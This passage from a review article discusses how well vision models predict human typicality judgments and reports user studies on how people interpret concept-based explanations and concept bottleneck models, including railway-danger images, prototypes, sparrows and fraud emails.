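More recently, Inbar and Golan (2025) tested vision transformers on the first kind of typicality in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*. They reanalysed an experiment in which about 30 people saw five photographs from a category and chose the most and least typical. Inbar and Golan kept 785 categories in which all five photographs clearly showed a member, so separating members from non-members would not help a model.

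Inbar and Golan combined five networks (an ImageNet classifier, CLIP, DINOv2, SimCLR and SLIP) with three ways of scoring a photograph: closeness to the category average, closeness to stored examples, and the raw score of a linear classifier. None of the scores was a class probability, so saturation could not hide differences between photographs.

The best of the 15 combinations was the ImageNet classifier with the category average, which predicted both of a person's choices 15.3% of the time. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, and the noise ceiling was 32.75%, so the model covered about 37% of the distance between them. Its advantage over the alternatives was not consistently statistically significant. The linear classifiers were clearly the most accurate at naming the category but not at predicting typicality. Similarly, in 2015, GoogLeNet made less than half as many classification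 errors as the other two networks but did not match people's ratings any better.

The 15 combinations made distinguishable predictions, so their similar accuracy does not mean they had all learned the same ordering. Reweighting the features improved the fit but not the predictions for new data. Inbar and Golan think this may be because each category had only one set of five photographs, much less data than Peterson and colleagues had for each domain.

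CLIP has done better with photographs or videos of people's actions. *Modeling typicality in human action perception with CLIP representations* found that CLIP's representations gave a robust account of how typical each example was. A smaller CLIP model and an image-only model with the same visual design and training images both predicted people's responses less well. The comparison suggests that scale matters, but it does not isolate the contribution of language.

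Other recent work has focused on similarity. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) found that distances in DINOv2 only partly agreed with people's. Google DeepMind (2025) adjusted a vision model to match human judgements, after which its representations formed clear groups such as animals, food and furniture. But a model can form clearer groups without ordering their members better, as the results on convexity and odd-one-out choices illustrate. Agreement on similarity may still be useful for explanation. In a small sample of six vision models, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found a strong correlation between interpretability and agreement with people's broad similarity judgements.

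Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, can also give ratings when asked, as ChatGPT did for words. The wording of the request can affect the ratings. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025), GPT-4o rated the similarity of rock photographs from 1 to 9, and its ratings clustered lower on the scale than people's. The researchers therefore tried telling it in a second prompt that most ratings should fall in the middle. A typicality test using this method would need to check whether changing the prompt in this way alters the order of the photographs or only the spread of the ratings.

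## What people make of concepts that match only partly

Readers can misunderstand a middling concept score even when the scores rank birds exactly as people do. Most research on how readers handle partial matches uses pictures instead of numbers. Some methods explain a network's decision by showing other images from the dataset that activate the network similarly. If a network classifies a photograph of someone walking on a railway track as dangerous, the explanation might be five pictures of other people near railways, none of which matches the original exactly.

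A loose match can have several causes. If one person in the five pictures is walking, another kneeling and a third standing, all of them on the tracks, the network may have learned that anyone on the tracks is in danger, whatever they are doing. This generalisation is useful because it should also work for actions that were rare in training. If all five people are standing, the network may be failing to distinguish walking from standing. If some of them are walking on a path away from the tracks, it may not be using the features that make the scene dangerous. To tell these cases apart, a reader must identify which features stay the same across the pictures and which vary.

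### Generalisations and mistakes in railway scenes

In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) tested whether people make this distinction. Thirty-three participants evaluated a simulated AI that classified 60 photographs of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not. Müller chose all the pictures by hand to control how they differed. Participants first said whether the AI's decision was correct. They then saw five snippets from other photographs, which supposedly showed what the AI had seen, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. Finally, they named the concept in the snippets and explained their rating.

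There were five kinds of concept. Müller treated a person's position relative to the tracks as the most relevant feature and the person's action as less relevant.

| Kind of concept | Snippets for a person walking on the tracks | Average rating | Average when participants agreed that a scene was dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 | 90.8 |
| Generalising | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 | 78.5 |
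| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 | 81.3 |
| Wrong relation | People walking on, beside or away from tracks | 39.9 | 65.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans | 31.9 | 44.3 |

Generalising concepts scored 8 points below precise ones and did not differ significantly from wrong actions. Müller had expected them to score as high as precise concepts and higher than wrong actions. Participants were much stricter about the tracks. The generalising and wrong-relation snippets both varied, but the wrong-relation ones scored 15 points lower, so participants were not just penalising variety. When participants disagreed with the AI's decision, all ratings were low, and those for precise, generalising and wrong-action concepts no longer differed significantly.

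The participants' comments and the names they gave the concepts suggest two reasons why they gave no credit for generalisation. Many may not have noticed the actions, which appeared in only 37% of the names for generalising concepts and 35% of those for wrong actions, while almost all the names mentioned the tracks. Those who noticed the actions may have disliked the variety. When participants commented on how much the snippets differed, they nearly always called it a fault, and nobody complained that a concept was too precise. They may have thought that the AI's task was to find the most similar pictures.

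The generalising and wrong-action concepts also differed in both correctness and consistency. The wrong-action snippets were consistently wrong, while the generalising ones were inconsistent but partly right. Participants could have given some credit for generalising and taken the same amount off for inconsistency. Not all the generalising concepts varied in action. For a person looking away from an approaching train, some snippets showed people whose view was blocked.

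The names also indicate how broad each participant's concept was. Some participants wrote "person on tracks" and others "person walking on tracks". A snippet showing someone kneeling on the rails fully matches the first concept but is at best a poor example of the second, so the same snippet can match fully for one participant and partly for another. Müller analysed the names and the ratings separately, so it is unknown whether participants with the broader concept rated generalisations higher.

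### When the background matches too well

Action could be relevant to danger, so participants may have had good reason to want it to match. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, therefore added the background of the scene, a feature that should not matter at all. They showed 59 new participants 128 stimuli, each with a photograph of a trespasser, a simulated AI's decision and five concept images. Four features matched the photograph in either all five concept images or only two or three.

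If a network relies on the background, the same background will keep appearing in the concept images. This can indicate overfitting, in which a network learns irrelevant details along with the relevant features, or shortcut learning, in which it learns irrelevant details instead of the relevant features. Either way, the network may fail when the same danger occurs somewhere else. In an instruction video, the researchers warned participants that concept images can be too similar to the original and that this casts doubt on whether the AI will recognise other images.

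| Feature | Average rating when it matched in all five images | When it varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

Participants preferred a match on each of the three relevant features, most strongly on distance. Their ratings of matching and varied backgrounds did not differ statistically significantly, mostly because participants were indifferent rather than because opposing preferences cancelled out. Forty of the 59 participants rated the two within 5 points of each other, 14 preferred matching backgrounds, and only 5 preferred varied ones, as the warning implied they should.

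When distance varied, participants sometimes gave higher ratings to concepts with a matching background, even though the background was irrelevant. This preference was significant in two of the eight combinations of the other three features, one in which only distance varied (p = 0.043) and one in which distance and direction varied but the action matched (p < 0.001). Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have wanted the AI to get at least something right. That explanation does not fit the case in which all three relevant features varied, because a matching background made no significant difference there.

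The researchers attribute the general indifference to participants answering an easier question. Participants may have ignored the background because they decided it does not matter to danger, without asking what its repetition reveals about the AI. Repetition would be harder to spot in practice than in this experiment, where an identical background reappeared, because a real network might rely on something looser, such as sunny weather or countryside.

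Both experiments measured approval of the AI, which is a limited test of understanding. A participant could notice the repeated background, conclude that the AI relies on it, and still give a high rating because the decision was correct. In the first experiment, Müller told participants that they could weigh the decision and the concept however they liked. No participant in either experiment had to predict what the AI would do with the same person in a different place, or decide whether to rely on it. Both experiments also used novices and a single domain. Train drivers pay more attention to people's actions and body language, so they might judge the same concepts differently.

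### The case for prototypes

A competing view is that people find partial matches easy to understand because they think in prototypes. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) defend this view in *Overlooked and Underutilized* for models that use tabular data, such as loan applications. The usual explanation for these models lists how much each column contributed to the decision. They argue that such lists require readers to weigh dozens of numbers, while comparing a case with a typical example is quick and intuitive. If the example looks wrong, the mismatch should prompt readers to examine the decision more closely.

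Karolczak and Stefanowski particularly recommend prototypical parts, which are small groups of columns that together form a concept. "Luxury property", for instance, could mean an area of at least 250 m², a distance of at most 2 km from the city centre and a construction year of 2020 or later. These ranges give the concept sharp boundaries, so a new, central home of 249 m² falls outside it. The prototypes in Rosch's theory, the basis of their argument, have no such boundaries. They want future networks to measure how similar a case is to each part, which would produce degrees of similarity, but a reader shown only the ranges would not see them.

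Karolczak and Stefanowski did not run a user study, but they cite a 2023 study by Davoodi and colleagues as evidence that prototypical parts make classifiers easier to interpret. They also cite a 2020 study by Jeyakumar and colleagues, in which people preferred explanations by example to lists of contributions and understood them better. That study covered images, text and audio but not tables, for which few methods based on prototypical parts exist. Karolczak and Stefanowski acknowledge that the cognitive benefits "remain largely unproven" in applied, high-stress settings.

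The railway experiments support only part of the argument. Participants reacted to a mismatch in something they considered important, such as the distance from the tracks. But a prototype can also reveal a flaw by matching on something irrelevant, and most participants did not object to such matches. Karolczak and Stefanowski expect readers to notice immediately if a model's concept of financial risk includes an applicant's ID number. They may be right, because a table names the column, whereas a repeated background has no label. The railway experiments do not test this case, because no participant saw a labelled feature.

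### Predicting a model from its concepts

If a model gives a penguin a score of 0.7 for "bird", a reader who takes the score as a probability may expect a different output for the next penguin than a reader who takes it as a measure of typicality. Researchers can therefore test understanding by asking people to predict a model's output with and without the scores. A limited search found no experiment that does this with graded concept scores, though it found several similar ones.

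In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) had 125 people work with explanations of a model that recognises types of places. Each explanation adds up points for concepts, so a bed might add 4.2 points to "bedroom" and a coffee table subtract 1.5. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph, and the interface calculated scores for four possible classes. The class with the highest score matched the model's output 65% of the time with 8 concepts and 64% with 32, compared with 25% for guessing. People who instead saw example images, the form of explanation closest to prototypes, took less time but were no more accurate, at 60%.

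These participants saw numbers for the classes, but each concept was either present or absent. A sofa bed would either count as a bed and add the full 4.2 points, or add nothing. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the annotators' labels led to the model's answer, so all the wrong predictions came from participants ticking different concepts from the annotators. Many of these differences were probably oversights, since people found only 72% of the concepts present when the list had 8 items and 57% when it had 32. Others may have been borderline cases, which the study did not count separately.

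Other prediction tests show how much a concept matters instead of how far it applies. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted a text classifier's output after seeing each concept's contribution to the result. A weakly present concept with a large weight can make a large contribution, so the contribution does not reveal how far the concept applies. *ConSim* (2025) describes a similar test in which a language model can replace the human reader. This makes large comparisons easier to run, but how a language model interprets a score of 0.7 is weak evidence of how a person would.

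Even readable numbers may not be enough for people to understand a model. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and watch a model's predictions and explanations change. They later predicted its output only slightly better than by guessing, and the explanations did not help. This was true even for linear models, which add up a weight for each word.

### Sliders and yes-or-no boxes

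Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, used concept values between 0 and 1. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin photographs with the help of a bottleneck model, and 104 others played Blackjack with a model's advice. All the dermatology experts and half the players could change the concept values with sliders. The researchers measured how often people agreed with the model and how often they were right, but not whether they could predict its output. Agreement alone doesn't show that people understand a model, because they can follow its advice without understanding it.

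The experts agreed with the model's original answer on 66% of the 32 diagnoses for which they moved a slider, and on 82% of the rest. Since the model was right on 70% of the photographs, Furby and colleagues conclude that using the sliders helped people to trust it appropriately. But the experts may have used the sliders mainly when they already doubted the model, which would lower agreement even if the sliders had no effect. Only 14 of the experts' 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. In Blackjack, players who saw concepts made better moves than those who saw only the model's advice (p = 0.042), but using the sliders brought no significant improvement.

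A middle value is hard to interpret in Blackjack, because a player either holds an ace or doesn't. A score of 0.6 for "ace" can only express the model's uncertainty, and the slider does not make this clear. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism. Its experiments, which had 705 participants, used boxes marked "detected" or "not detected" instead. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure", and the other told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". In both tasks, some participants could change the boxes.

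| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI support | 76% | 73% |
| Correct with the AI's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Correct with concepts that participants could change | 83% | 83% |
| Share of boxes changed when the model's value differed from the annotation | 22% | 33% |
| Share of boxes changed when the two matched | 9% | 5% |

In the sparrow task, participants were right more often on the photographs where they changed a box (88% against 79%), but the email task showed no such difference. Bogani and colleagues recommend using concepts that are as objective as possible, because vague ones may obscure the reasons for a model's answer. The two tasks also differed in familiarity, so vagueness may not be the only reason for the different results.

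The recommendation would rule out many of the concepts that people apply by degree. For example, two people may agree that an email puts mild pressure on its reader but disagree about whether to call that pressure "detected". Participants' changes followed the annotations less closely for emails than for sparrows, which is consistent with some participants using a different threshold. An experiment could test whether showing the degree helps by giving one group "time pressure: 0.6" and another "time pressure: detected" for the same emails, then asking both to predict the model's answer.
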